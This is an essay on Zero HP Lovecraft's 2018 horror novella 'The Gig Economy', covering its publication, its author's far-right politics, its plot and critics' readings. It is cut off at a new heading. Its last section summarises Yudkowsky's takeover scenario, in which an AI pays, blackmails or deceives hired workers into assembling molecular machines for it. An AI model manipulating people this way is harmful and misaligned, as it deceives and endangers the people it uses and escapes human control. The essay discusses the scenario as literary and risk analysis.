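# "The Gig Economy" by Zero HP Lovecraft: a horror story about working for an unknown machine

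## The author, the publication and the internet of 2018

"The Gig Economy" is a horror novella that the pseudonymous writer Zero HP Lovecraft posted on a WordPress blog in May 2018. Its narrator, a young man who lives in his parents' basement, takes small paid jobs from an app without knowing whom they serve, and eventually finds that one of them came from something not quite human. The novella is written in the style of H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer of the early twentieth century, and set among the errand apps, cryptocurrencies, Reddit threads and tweets of 2018. It can be read as a parable about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, and about how such a machine might act in the physical world by paying people who don't know what they are part of.

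### Publication

The story's web address contains the date 11 May 2018. When David Yates reviewed the novella on 22 May, in *The Gig Economy* on davidyat.es, it was still the only post on the author's blog. It was therefore the writer's first story, at least under this name, and the year 2017, which sometimes appears beside the title, is too early. Matthew Loftus linked to the same address on 14 June in *The Gig Economy* (2018), a short post on the site of the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, where he quoted the opening and described the novella as "a wild short story". The address ends in "-2", a suffix WordPress adds when another item on the same blog already has the same title. That item could have been an abandoned draft.

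Two more novellas followed, "God-Shaped Hole" in 2019 and "Don't Make Me Think" in 2021. In *Dying for Love of Power*, published in Athwart, the essayist Salvator R. Tarnmoor (also a pseudonym) matches each of the three novellas to a product: the errand app TaskRabbit for "The Gig Economy", the Oculus virtual-reality headset for "God-Shaped Hole" and Neuralink's brain implants for "Don't Make Me Think". The writer later moved to the newsletter platform Substack. Reletter's directory entry, *Zero HP Lovecraft*, dates the newsletter to about 2020 and lists 38 issues, all free, the latest an open letter to people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

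In November 2021 he published a collection, *They Had No Deepness of Earth*, whose title comes from the parable of the sower in the King James Bible. According to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, buyers got it through Canonic, a marketplace where authors publish their own work and take payment in a currency called Bitcoin SV. They received an ebook and an NFT, or non-fungible token, which is an entry on a blockchain that records who owns a particular item. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and that no single one can secretly rewrite. The owner could redeem the token for a leather-bound copy with sewn pages and artificially aged paper, or sell the token to someone else. Four days after announcing the book, he was directing latecomers to the resale market. In *King of the Weird*, an interview in the magazine Countere, he said that this first release had only 200 copies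 and that a larger one would come later.

The collection very probably reprints "The Gig Economy", although neither CoinGeek, which describes a book of "eldritch and hair-raising tales", nor Tarnmoor gives a table of contents. Tarnmoor treats the three novellas as the core of the work he is reviewing, and he worries in a footnote about how well their embedded images and hyperlinks will survive in print. That worry makes sense only if the novellas are in the book. Most readers will have found the story online anyway, since a limited leather edition for cryptocurrency holders would reach few people.

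### The name, and the kind of horror it promises

The pseudonym is a pun. In video games and role-playing games, HP stands for hit points, the amount of damage a character can take before dying. Tarnmoor, who explains the joke in Athwart, reads the name as both a gamer's introduction and a warning that civilisation has almost run out of life. He takes his essay's title from a further pun on *Kraft*, the German word for power. The writer discussed the alias on the podcast Both/And (2019), whose hosts introduced him as an "anonymous horrorist". His Twitter handle, @0x49fa98, is a programmer's joke, the computer code for a bright green.

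The "Lovecraft" in the name signals the genre. Lovecraft founded cosmic horror, in which a character discovers powers that are indifferent to people and beyond their understanding. Ghosts in older stories want revenge or a proper burial, but the things in Lovecraft's stories mostly want nothing from people, who suffer by getting in their way or simply by learning that they exist. The philosopher John Gray, whom Oldstyle Tales quotes, summarises the outlook behind the stories as the view that the human mind is an accident in a universe that does not care what becomes of the species. Tarnmoor reduces the slight plot to a protagonist's gradual discovery of an abyss under his own feet, and the protagonist usually goes mad. The formula has lasted, and an essay in Strange Horizons traces it through Stephen King and Jorge Luis Borges to a popular role-playing game in which the player loses a little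 sanity with each revelation.

The Claremont Review of Books picks out the start of "The Call of Cthulhu" as perhaps Lovecraft's best expression of the idea. He wrote there that what is merciful about the world is "the inability of the human mind to correlate all its contents". People are safe until the sciences one day put the facts together, and the result will be madness or a flight into a new dark age. In Zero HP Lovecraft's version of the sentence, which Yates quotes on davidyat.es, "merciful" becomes "menacing", and the inability of the mind becomes "the ability of the cloud to correlate its contents". The cloud is the remote computers on which companies store and process other people's data. The rewording alters the premise considerably, because Lovecraft's catastrophe lay in the future and depended on scholars comparing notes, while the internet companies of 2018 already correlated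 data as part of their ordinary business.

### Anonymity and working habits

In the interview with Countere, the writer says that very few people in his life know about his fiction. He wants to keep the number as small as possible because even close friends don't value the secret as he does, and he says he would have told no one if he had known how it would turn out. He traces his anonymity to old internet forums, where everyone used a screen name and people thought it corny to connect it with a real one. He had been using Twitter "as a confession box" and had not expected readers. He began to tell himself that he was a writer only months later, when he was posting more often.

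He has since come to see the arrangement as useful, and says that the tension between an ordinary working life and a secret one feeds the fiction. He writes around a nine-to-five job, a little during the week and more at weekends, and does much of the writing on his phone while out walking. The exception was "Don't Make Me Think", a novella containing thousands of emojis. His phone often failed to load the text, and he had to add the emojis on a laptop.

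These habits are unusually relevant to "The Gig Economy" because its narrator also lives through a phone and an online persona, and takes his assignments wherever he happens to be. Yates quotes a line that describes car rides, bathroom breaks and airports as "corridors of ideas", idle moments that people now pass through while staring at text and images. Zero HP Lovecraft, who composes fiction on his phone as he walks, is describing his own day there, apparently with some affection.

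### Politics

The writer is on the far right. When Countere asked him about people who call him "alt-right", he said he avoids labels and is probably "quite far to the right of most people". He said the one label he is more or less comfortable with is neoreactionary.

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian movement that grew up on blogs in the 2000s and 2010s. Its founder, the programmer Curtis Yarvin, wrote as Mencius Moldbug. A summary reposted in The NewsTalkers' *JD Vance's Ideological Allies* describes Yarvin as a self-described monarchist who thinks a visionary leader should seize power and dismantle the existing regime. In his scheme, a chief executive runs the state much like a company, and residents can leave but can't vote. The movement overlaps with the alt-right. Zoda (2021), in the rhetoric master's thesis *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, counts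 neoreactionaries as part of a broader alt-right "reactosphere". Many journalists began their accounts of the alt-right with Gamergate, the online harassment campaign of 2014 over video games, but Splinter's *A mysterious author just wrote a fascinating history of the alt-right* points out that neoreactionary groups already existed by then. The pseudonymous historian whom Splinter discusses calls neoreaction neo-fascist.

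Zero HP Lovecraft calls himself pro-market and says he does not care for people who oppose markets. He believes that intelligence is hereditary and that advanced societies are using up their supply of it because the people who build the technology have too few children. He calls this supply "bio-capital", and the same idea appears in the publicity for his book. He thinks that right-wing memes did real damage to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, and that the platforms then changed their algorithms to prevent a repeat. He no longer attends church, but he considers Christianity a heritage worth passing on even among nonbelievers. His larger ambition, as quoted in Countere, is to replace "the reigning epistemology" and create a new history, a new aesthetic and a new religion.

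His Twitter account is cruder than the interview. Xenogothic's *Neoreactionary Postmodernism* (2023) describes it as full of racism and misogyny, and Tarnmoor, who admires the fiction, finds the persona much less persuasive.

A reader couldn't predict the novella from this background. As a defender of markets, he might have written a cheerful story about an app that matches idle young men with useful errands, but he wrote one in which the errands lead to a demon of greed. The horror works even for readers who don't share his politics.

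### What the story takes for granted

In the opening, which Mere Orthodoxy reproduces, the narrator introduces himself as "a NEET living in my parents' basement". NEET stands for "not in education, employment or training". British officials used the category in the 1990s to count young people who had dropped out of both school and work, and users of internet forums later adopted it as a half-ashamed, half-defiant name for themselves. Online, the narrator pretends to be someone who is only ironically pretending to be a NEET. He may not qualify as one under the usual statistical rules, since labour surveys generally count a person as employed after a single hour of paid work in the week, and he does paid work all the time. But he does not feel employed, and he has no employer he could name or job he would mention if asked what he did.

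He also complains that the future has let him down. Cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers and giant corporations that flourished in the 1980s and early 1990s, had led him to expect samurai swords and virtual-reality pirates. Instead he got arguments with strangers on a few large platforms funded by advertising. The swords are probably a nod to *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel, which Tarnmoor names in Athwart as the inspiration for the novella's premise. Stephenson's hero carries a pair of them and does gig work of a kind that later moved to apps, delivering pizza and selling scraps of information freelance.

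Gig work means short paid tasks, taken one at a time and usually through an app, without a lasting employer. A customer posts an errand, a nearby worker accepts it, and the app handles the payment and keeps a share. TaskRabbit was one of the first such services. State Library of Queensland's *The Evolution of the Gig Economy*, a blog post from May 2017, recalls reading in 2011 about a TaskRabbit worker who earned extra money delivering cupcakes. It treats those deliveries as part of an early and rather innocent stage of gig work, which by 2017 had extended to inspections for insurance claims. A University of Bath blog cites a figure from the payroll company Paychex of 11% growth in the number of independent contractors in August 2018. The law was still unsettled, and rulings on what gig companies owed their workers differed between countries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Uncertain Status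 of Gig Work* quotes *The Economist*'s view that the battle had "a long way to run".

The other craze at the time was cryptocurrency. The price of one bitcoin rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 that December, and new ventures raised billions of dollars by selling their own digital tokens, often with little more than a website and a prospectus. By the time "The Gig Economy" appeared, bitcoin had fallen to less than half its peak price, although plenty of people still expected to get rich. The narrator names two hobbies, speculating on cryptocurrency and shitposting, which he defines as putting so little effort into an online presence that nobody can blame him when it is dull.

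The story joins the two crazes by having smart contracts pay for the gigs. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically once its conditions are met. Somebody writes the conditions and sends the program money, which it holds until it receives evidence that the worker has done the job. It then sends the money to an account the worker has named. No bank or manager approves the payment, and nobody can take it back unless the program allows it. The evidence is the weak point because a program can check anything on its own blockchain but not whether a parcel reached a doorstep, so a person, a phone or a sensor has to report that.

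The worker may see the party putting up the money only as a long string of letters and digits. That string could belong to a neighbour, a company in another country, or another program.

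## What happens in the story and how it is told

The narrator of "The Gig Economy" takes jobs from clients he knows nothing about. In the passage that Mere Orthodoxy reproduces, he begins, "Lately, I have not been feeling quite myself." This sets up a joke about his online persona, but on a second reading it may be a symptom of one of his jobs, which changes how he perceives the world.

Before any of that happens, he explains how he thinks the world works. He sees corporations as organisms that signal to one another through markets and reach people through brands, which take up slots in our "Dunbar rings". The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that a person can keep up only about 150 relationships, arranged in circles with the closest few at the center. A company that has made itself feel like a friend therefore takes up a slot that a friend could have filled.

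The narrator describes the internet as an ocean that people invent as they explore it, with room for dragons, leviathans and shoggoths. The shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, where an ancient race breeds them as slave labour and they eventually rebel. He has also heard people online predict that at the bottom of the ocean we will "discover or build a god" that will abolish scarcity and make people "fungible with capital". Fungible things are interchangeable, like ten-dollar notes. He finishes with "Amen", obviously joking, but when he looks into the source of one of his jobs, he finds a god of money, which is more or less what he described.

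### A delivery, from the worker's side

Tarnmoor recounts the plot in Athwart, and Yates quotes many of the narrator's sentences on davidyat.es. In Tarnmoor's account, the narrator takes whatever jobs the app sends him, such as picking up and delivering an unmarked package or overseeing someone else who is doing the same.

To make a delivery like this, the narrator needs to know where to collect the package, where to take it and what he will earn. He doesn't need to know what is in it, and with no label on the wrapping he can't easily work out who sent it. The smart contract pays him once it has evidence that the package has arrived, and his dealings with the client are then over. He isn't paid for any time he spends wondering about the contents.

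The overseer has the seemingly odd job of watching another stranger carry a box. Tarnmoor does not say why the app wants overseers, but a client who can't go and look would have good reason to hire one, since somebody has to report to the smart contract that the parcel has arrived. The overseer only has to know that somebody should turn up at a certain place with a package. If the police stopped both workers, they could tell the truth about everything they had done and still not explain what was going on, even though nobody had lied to them.

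The narrator doesn't seem to mind. In a line quoted on davidyat.es, he says he normally fulfils his smart contracts and goes back to reading Deleuze and Guattari, two French philosophers who wrote about capitalism and desire. By "reading" he means playing shooting games with the PDF open on his other monitor.

### The experiment

One day he accepts a different sort of assignment and takes part in neurological experiments in what Tarnmoor calls "sensory refactorization". Programmers refactor software when they reorganise its code without changing what it does. Applied to a person, the word suggests that the eyes and ears work as before, but the brain sorts what they take in differently.

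The narrator's own description fits this fairly well. "Chaos had crystallized into intuition," he says, and he feels that he has relearned how to use his senses. He has also acquired what he calls "virtual senses", which sit on top of the old ones but are "orthogonal" to them. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, so walking north takes a person no further east. By analogy, the new senses pick up something that sight and hearing would miss however sharp they became.

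That something appears to be money and information. In a sentence Yates quotes, the narrator feels "as if all capital and data had become extensions of my body". The narrator cites Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, who found that people wearing headsets could learn to operate bodies quite unlike their own, such as a lobster's. The brain keeps a map of the body, which neurologists call the cortical homunculus, and the narrator claims that this map can stretch to include things that are not flesh.

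A real experiment came close to this. In a 2015 TED talk, the neuroscientist David Eagleman described a vest that turns data into patterns of vibration on the wearer's torso. One volunteer felt a pattern for five seconds, pressed one of two buttons and then got feedback on his choice. He did not know that the pattern encoded live stock market data, or that he was choosing whether to buy or sell.

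The narrator's vocabulary also connects his new senses with artificial intelligence. Another line that Yates quotes describes deep learning systems as "eyes that see hyperplanes of relatedness". Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, trains a program on examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings. The program turns a picture or a word into a long list of numbers, which give its position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Similar things end up near one another, and a hyperplane is a flat boundary that can separate one group from the next. When the narrator describes capital and data as part of his body, he speaks of "high dimensional ley lines", which combines the same geometry with mysticism. The experiment seems to have given him a little of the program's ability to detect connections that he can't put into words. Elsewhere he compares certain memories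 to dreams, in which people know things "with neither evidence nor the need for it".

### The book and the song

Meanwhile he has become obsessed with rare books. Tarnmoor says they attract him as relics from before the digital age, which seem to have an almost magical power. The narrator's remarks on immutability, which Yates quotes, supply a more technical reason. Programmers work hard to make digital records that nobody can alter, and blockchains are their best attempt so far. But the narrator observes that "in the world of atoms and artifacts" this kind of permanence is "the default". An old book stays much as the scribe or printer left it unless somebody damages it.

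The two strands meet when he discovers that the experiment came from "an entity not quite human", whose origin is hidden in an ancient codex, or bound book, that nobody has scanned. By 2018 Google alone had scanned more than 25 million books, and anyone who did all his research through a search engine could easily think that nothing important was missing. The narrator lives on the internet but has to look elsewhere to find out who has been employing him there. Tarnmoor reports the discovery but leaves out the detective work that leads up to it.

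The answer involves the god Mammon, the Tower of Babel and a song. "Mammon" is an Aramaic word for wealth, and in the Gospels Jesus says that nobody can serve both God and mammon. Later Christian writers made Mammon a demon. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he admires the gold pavement even in heaven.

People who hear the song become infinitely greedy, and their language breaks down. Tarnmoor copies out a sample: "The figularshis morror. Mareath ame whicand to ide." The letters follow the patterns of English, and a few short words are real. The mathematician Claude Shannon produced similar nonsense in 1948 by choosing letters according to how often they follow one another in real English. Whether or not Zero HP Lovecraft used a program to write the sample, it reads like the work of something that has learned the statistics of a language without learning what any of the words mean.

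In Genesis, people who share a language start building a tower to heaven. God confuses their speech, so they can no longer cooperate and the building stops. The song also confuses speech, but the people who hear it want more than ever, and their desires can sustain a market. Two traders with no common language can still do business if they can agree on a price. The narrator's jobs are similar, since he and his clients have nothing to discuss once he has accepted the terms.

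Tarnmoor follows the babble from Mesopotamian cuneiform through medieval copyists and Gutenberg's press to the internet. Cuneiform is an apt start, because most of the earliest tablets are accounts of things like grain, livestock and rations, and people used writing for bookkeeping for some centuries before they used it for stories. Tarnmoor also says that the first mass-produced object was a coin, which is probably wrong. Mesopotamian potters were making crude clay bowls in enormous numbers more than two thousand years before the first coins. Many archaeologists think the bowls held workers' rations, so they would also fit a story about work.

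### The ending

The narrator does not escape. Yates describes the ending as a deranged monologue and presumes that it marks a descent into madness. In Tarnmoor's outline of all three novellas, the horror drives the hero mad and the reader is left with a record of what destroyed him. Somebody who had heard the song would also be expected to speak incoherently, so the narrator may be infected as well as insane.

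The story ends with the line "The only way out is through!" It resembles a line in Robert Frost's 1914 poem "A Servant to Servants", where an exhausted farm wife quotes her husband's opinion that "the best way out is always through". She has been in an asylum and now spends her days cooking for hired men. The resemblance may be accidental, since the phrase has long been common in self-help. In this story it also sounds like accelerationism, the philosopher Nick Land's view that capitalism and technology drive themselves toward machine intelligence, whatever people want. An accelerationist would say that nobody can go back, and by this point the narrator seems to find that idea exciting.

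Neither Tarnmoor nor Yates says who operates the app. Tarnmoor traces only one assignment, the experiment, to the entity, so the app could be an ordinary business with one very unusual customer. They also don't connect the unmarked packages with the codex or the song, so the deliveries may be part of the entity's plan or unrelated errands for other people. Near the end, Yates complains of "tangled implication", which suggests that Zero HP Lovecraft doesn't explain the scheme plainly.

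It is also unclear whether the entity is an AI. Tarnmoor calls it a superintelligence only indirectly, in a footnote that compares the story with Land's ideas. It comes from an ancient book, so it is hard to see it as simply a program that some company wrote. But it also hires people through an app and is interested in rewiring their senses, which is unlike a traditional demon. At the start, the narrator speaks of a god that people would "discover or build", and the plot is consistent with either.

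### Documents, screenshots and invented websites

Tarnmoor estimates that perhaps half of the novella is straight narration, two fifths is text from documents the protagonist comes across, and about a tenth is screenshots. Countere mentions tweets, Reddit comments and posts from the anonymous message board 4chan. Tarnmoor adds pages from smartphone apps and messages from the workplace chat program Slack. Some of these images advance the plot, and others only show the world where the narrator spends his time.

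Tarnmoor has a good explanation of why the second sort are there. A novelist usually has to describe the rooms and streets around a character, but this narrator's surroundings are mostly words, so the author can show a Reddit thread directly. A paraphrase would lose the layout, the usernames and the tone, which are a large part of what the narrator sees all day.

The story also works for a while as a kind of hoax. Yates found that it looks at first like a flowery, rambling blog post, and that readers realise it is fiction when they start to google its references. Some of the subreddits (topic-based forums on Reddit) and cryptocurrencies it mentions do not exist. This was easy to miss in May 2018, when there were well over a thousand real cryptocurrencies, many with ridiculous names. A suspicious reader has to search for the source of something that turned up on a screen, as the narrator does.

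The voices can be hard to sort out. Yates counts two narrators and finds that they sound the same, though he does not identify the second, while Tarnmoor writes of a single protagonist. Other characters include a couple of programmers who work in financial technology. In one scene the speaker looks out a window at a view of the city that only "series b funding" could buy. Series B is a start-up's second large round of investment, so the story at some point leaves the basement for the offices of people who have profited more from the internet.

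### What comes from Stephenson and what comes from Lovecraft

"The Gig Economy" shares much more with *Snow Crash* than swords and freelance deliveries. In Stephenson's novel, Snow Crash is both a drug and a computer image that wrecks the minds of programmers who look at it. Its victims babble in something like ancient Sumerian. Stephenson explains this with a theory about Babel, in which Sumerian acted on the brain much as code acts on a computer, and anyone who knew the right words could program other people. The god Enki ended this with an incantation that broke up the common language. A telecommunications billionaire has dug up the old tablets and wants to program people again.

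Zero HP Lovecraft keeps the Mesopotamian background, infectious words and babbling victims of *Snow Crash*, but he is much less hopeful about the outcome. In Stephenson's novel, the confusion of languages rescued humanity, and the heroes can use Enki's incantation to rescue it again. Tarnmoor finds nothing in "The Gig Economy" to suggest that anyone could reverse the process. Stephenson's villain is also a man the other characters can find and fight, and Tarnmoor describes no such villain in the novella.

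Tarnmoor also credits Stephenson with giving the writer permission to stop the story and explain things at length. In *Snow Crash*, a talking library program lectures the hero on Sumerian myth for whole chapters. The narrator of "The Gig Economy" can get his explanations from the documents he finds.

Lovecraft used documents in the same way. In "The Call of Cthulhu" a man reads the papers of his dead great-uncle, a professor. He finds notes on a young sculptor's dreams, a police inspector's story about a cult and, later, a sailor's manuscript. None of these proves much alone, and he is in danger only after he puts them together. Lovecraft's characters also often come to harm through rare books. The most famous is the *Necronomicon*, which he invented and listed beside real titles so convincingly that readers tried to buy it. The fake subreddits and coins in "The Gig Economy" are a modern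 version of this technique.

The most direct borrowing is the altered opening of "The Call of Cthulhu", with its menacing cloud. It begins a section partway through the novella, and Yates says that it reworks Lovecraft's whole first paragraph. He compares the method to Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a text, and to the way people online make new jokes by changing the words in old ones. The grammar of the sentence stays the same, so a reader who knows Lovecraft recognizes the original. Lovecraft's narrator wrote "The most merciful thing in the world, I think", and was describing the human mind. The new sentence describes the cloud correlating its contents and omits "I think", which leaves no narrator in the sentence.

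## What critics and bloggers made of it

Only a handful of readers have left a record of what they thought of "The Gig Economy". The earliest review seems to be the one Yates published on davidyat.es eleven days after the novella came out. He admired the rewritten Lovecraft sentence more than almost anything else in the novella. He wrote that "small brains" put existing memes into their stories, while this author had understood how memes work and could write with the same logic.

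### Two early readers

Yates had never before read a horror story about technology whose author clearly knew the subject and drew the horror from it. In many such stories, the technology is only a vehicle for a supernatural threat. The curse in the Japanese film *Ring*, for example, could have spread by letter instead of videotape. Yates thought this novella was about something frightening in the machines themselves, which were becoming too numerous and complicated for anyone to control or understand.

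He said it would rattle anyone who, like him, can't look at a "deep dreaming picture" for more than a minute. He meant the output of DeepDream, a program that Google engineers released in 2015. It repeatedly alters a photograph to strengthen whatever an object-recognition network faintly detects in it. A network trained on many pictures of dogs will fill a cloudy sky with snouts and eyes. The comparison suits the story, whose narrator has his own senses rearranged in a similar way.

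Yates thought the introduction was strong but found the change of pace a little over halfway through jarring. He also complained of "tumours" of academic showing off in the prose, where the narrator explains ideas in a way that displays the author's learning without helping the reader understand them. He allowed that this might be characterisation, since a young man who pretends to read Deleuze would probably talk like that.

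The excuse doesn't cover the other characters, who talk like that too. Yates knew some financial programmers and did not believe that two of them would say "elanguescence" in casual conversation. The word is best known from English translations of Kant, who used it for the possibility of a soul gradually fading to nothing. It suits a story about a man losing himself to a machine, but that makes it more obvious that the author chose it. Even so, Yates counted "more home-runs than strike-outs".

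Loftus recommended the story on Mere Orthodoxy about three weeks later, without giving reasons. His extract ends with the narrator's mock prayer, where a Christian reader might well stop, though he doesn't explain the choice. The post is useful mainly as a sign that the story had quickly found a reader outside blockchain circles and philosophy blogs.

Neither of them mentions the author's politics. They may not have known about them, because the blog Yates found contained nothing except the novella.

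### Money and language

Tarnmoor's essay in Athwart, published about three and a half years later when the collection was going on sale, is the only detailed interpretation among the four. He reads "The Gig Economy" as a story about two kinds of abstraction, money and language. Money abstracts from things people value, and language abstracts from what they see, hear and feel. A coin can stand for a sheep but preserves only its price, and the word "sheep" leaves out the smell and noise of any particular animal. Both are useful because people can pass a coin or a word around much more easily than a sheep.

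Tarnmoor's argument about the song depends on an old meaning of "common sense". For Aristotle and his medieval followers, it was the faculty that combines the separate senses, so that a person perceives one sheep rather than a white patch, a bleat and a smell. He thinks capitalism has added a nose for profit to the five natural senses. He calls it a "virtual sensation", which recalls the narrator's description of what the experiment did to him. Ordinary language lets the parts of a mind deal with one another, much as money lets strangers trade, but it can't accommodate the new sense. That requires another language, which in the story is the babble of Mammon.

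Tarnmoor compares the babble to the language of law, which supports every economic abstraction and which only "Mammon's lawyer-priests" understand. The comparison has some merit. Legal documents create companies and debts, and most of the people who depend on those documents never read them. Tarnmoor doesn't mention the narrator's smart contracts, but they would be an even better example, because they move workers' money using code that most of the workers couldn't read.

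The comparison to legal language works for a layman reading page forty of a loan agreement, but much less well for the lawyer who drafted it. Legal language is difficult largely because lawyers are trying to be exact. A client can ask what a clause means and get an answer, and a court can enforce the clause, whereas nobody can say what a "morror" is.

Tarnmoor is more convincing on how the new Lovecraft differs from the old one. He says that human reason in H. P. Lovecraft's stories is too limited to cope with what is out there, while in Zero HP Lovecraft's it has no such limit and builds the thing that destroys it. The ancient codex seems not to fit this reading, since no engineer built Mammon, but Tarnmoor counts books as technology too. He cites the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan for the idea that the handwritten book was once the most advanced means of separating people from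 their senses. The narrator is therefore mistaken to turn to rare books as an escape from the digital world, because they belong to an earlier stage of the same process.

Tarnmoor finds the same longing for something solid in the author's habit of pasting in screenshots. They look like evidence, but they are as digital as everything else on the screen. Yates thought most of the pictures of tweets could be cut, though he found a couple poignant. He has a point, because a good reason for using screenshots in general doesn't justify keeping any particular one.

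### The dispute over the ending

Yates believed the final monologue meant something but found it too obscure, and compared it to an enormous ball of rubber bands. He added that he had the same trouble with some of Lovecraft's stories and that "perhaps the real issue resides with me".

Tarnmoor, who doesn't complain about the ending, offers the explanation Yates was missing. If the sense for profit has outgrown human language, a narrator who has acquired it won't be able to tell anyone clearly what has happened to him, and his incoherence is the last event of the plot. This would also explain some of the earlier sentences that Yates found overwrought. They are about deep learning, dreamlike memories and the feeling of having capital for a body, which a person might reasonably struggle to put into words.

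Tarnmoor's explanation only partly answers Yates. Tarnmoor is interpreting the babble, which he says "does not go on for long", while Yates is objecting to a whole monologue that ends in an ordinary English phrase. Explaining why a passage is confusing also doesn't make it better to read. The American critic Yvor Winters used the term "fallacy of imitative form" for the mistaken belief that writing about disorder has to be disorderly itself. H. P. Lovecraft seldom made this mistake, and his narrators usually speak in complete sentences even when they insist that what they saw was indescribable.

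Yates judged the story on its own, within days of its appearance. Tarnmoor could compare it with two more of the author's novellas, and all three lead to madness. It is easier to be patient with an obscure ending after reading others like it by the same author. A newcomer is likely to react as Yates did, but Tarnmoor's account is a good reason to reread the last pages.

### Beside the later novellas

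Tarnmoor considers "God-Shaped Hole" the most successful of the three stories, ahead of "The Gig Economy", partly because its form suits its subject. The novella's hero looks for a real human connection in a world where people use virtual-reality goggles mostly for pornography. He fails to find one, just as the reader opens one hyperlink after another expecting an explanation that never arrives. "Don't Make Me Think" is about brain implants that control their owners and outlaws who imagine they have escaped. Tarnmoor finds it slightly more hopeful because its closing scene hints at an authority that might care about more than keeping its own power.

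Tarnmoor roughly matches the three novellas to money, sex and power. He also reads them as a sequence, in which the fragmented experience of "The Gig Economy" and the inflamed desire of "God-Shaped Hole" lead to the loss of free will in the third. Plato compared a well-ordered soul to a well-ordered city, and Tarnmoor thinks the author's real subject is how digital technology has destroyed the correspondence between the two.

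Tarnmoor considers the collection "a major literary achievement", but he suspects that its author can't go much further without changing. He says the stories fascinate readers and then leave them relieved to have finished. He blames the author's *libido dominandi*, Augustine's term for the lust to dominate. In his view, a man obsessed with power and horrified at having none can describe the trap very well but can't imagine anybody living a good life inside it. Tarnmoor, who argues as a Christian, says the author needs a positive vision of the human being that people would make real sacrifices for.

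This is a lot to ask of a horror writer, and H. P. Lovecraft never managed it. Readers who don't want religious guidance from horror can ignore the prescription. But the diagnosis is harder to dismiss, because nothing in Tarnmoor's or Yates's account of "The Gig Economy" suggests that the narrator loves anyone, so he has very little to lose when Mammon's song takes hold of him.

### Whether the politics matter

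In February 2023, Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, recalled that Zero HP Lovecraft's first story was "praised almost universally" by bloggers who were then rather taken with Nick Land. As he remembered it, they thought the story was far better than fan fiction and an original continuation of Lovecraft. Colquhoun had forgotten the title, but it was almost certainly "The Gig Economy".

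Colquhoun says that by 2023 few people on the left would admit they had been enthralled by the story. He blames the racism and misogyny of the author's Twitter account, which had blocked him years earlier. He is recalling one circle of bloggers five years later, and he has a reason to dislike the author. Even so, he still calls the stories "effective and affective" on first reading, and he doesn't claim to have reread them and found them worse than he remembered.

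There is a decent case for judging the story separately from its author's politics. Yates praised its grasp of technology and criticised its dialogue, and neither verdict depends on those politics. Tarnmoor goes further and thinks the fiction undermines the author's persona. He describes the author on Twitter as treating the market as wiser than any person and objecting to anyone interfering with it, whereas in the novella something very like that market is a demon.

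Fisher's view of H. P. Lovecraft suggests the opposite. Lovecraft's racism entered his work through the monsters, which express his disgust at foreigners and at mixture of every kind. According to Colquhoun, Fisher thought the most reactionary element of the tales was bound up with the most radical one. Lovecraft loathed the artistic avant-garde, yet his stories became "fatally infected" with it. If that is right, a reader who tries to set aside the disgust will also lose much of the stories' power.

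Colquhoun extends the argument to the online right of his own day, which despises ordinary people, or "normies", but can't separate itself from them. He is writing about Twitter accounts, not the novella, but his description fits the novella's opening, in which internet users are "pointless argument vegetables" grown to look at advertisements. The phrase is contemptuous, but the narrator uses "we" and so is included in the insult.

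Early readers showed that the story's quality can be judged apart from its author's politics, but its meaning is harder to separate from them. Tarnmoor calls the author's beliefs about money fatalistic, and the story is fatalistic in the same way. Neither he nor Yates mentions anyone who complains to a regulator, organises the other workers or asks a court who the client is. A writer who thought these remedies worked would have had to explain why they failed. Readers can find "The Gig Economy" frightening and still notice that its author ruled them out before he started.

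### How many people read it

There are no public readership figures for the novella. CoinGeek called it "vastly popular" and said that critics and readers rated it highly, but gave no numbers and named no critics. The article promoted the sale of the author's next book on Canonic, whose founder, Ardian Tola, had appeared on CoinGeek's livestream earlier that year. It also said the new book was getting excellent reviews. Its example was a line by Alex Kaschuta, surely a joke, calling the author "our generation's foremost empath".

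CoinGeek adds that somebody has described Zero HP Lovecraft as "the most important fiction writer on Weird Right Twitter", a loose group of mostly pseudonymous right-wing accounts. Countere repeats the phrase and credits it to Athwart. The phrase is Tarnmoor's, so the three publications carry one man's opinion. He admitted that he couldn't compare the book with the work of every other online subculture's favourite writer.

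None of the few available numbers directly measures the novella's reception. The 200 copies of the leather edition show that the author had some devoted followers by 2021. Reletter prints two unlabelled figures beside each recent issue of his newsletter, presumably likes and comments. They are 501 and 96 for his letter to Harris voters, and no higher than 184 and 44 for the four earlier issues it lists. These figures are respectable for a free newsletter, but they date from years after the novella, and the highest are for a political letter.

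Substantial reviews are especially hard to find from the rationalists, a community of bloggers and forum users who have argued about superintelligence since the 2000s. They seem like natural readers for the story, because one of their best-known thought experiments, Roko's basilisk, concerns an idea that supposedly endangers anyone who learns it, and Mammon's song works in much the same way. Much of the conversation about the story probably took place on Twitter, where posts disappear when somebody deletes an account.

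## Could a machine use paid workers this way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky described something close to the plot of "The Gig Economy" in a 2008 chapter on artificial intelligence and global risk, ten years before the story appeared. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist whose writing started much of the rationalist community. He was responding to the assumption that a program inside a computer can do little harm because it has no hands.

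In his example, an AI works out how to design proteins that do particular chemical jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and send it by courier. It then finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool with a cover story, and that person receives the vials and mixes them as instructed. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones, after which it no longer needs hired help. The person with the vials might work for an hour. The laboratory staff also work for the AI, though as far as they know they are filling an ordinary order.

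Yudkowsky meant this as one possible route among many, and the chemistry is very speculative. The hiring is much less speculative, because plenty of people already work for clients they know only through email and a payment. His AI, like Lovecraft's monsters, neither loves nor hates people, but it could use their atoms for something else.

### The market as the machine

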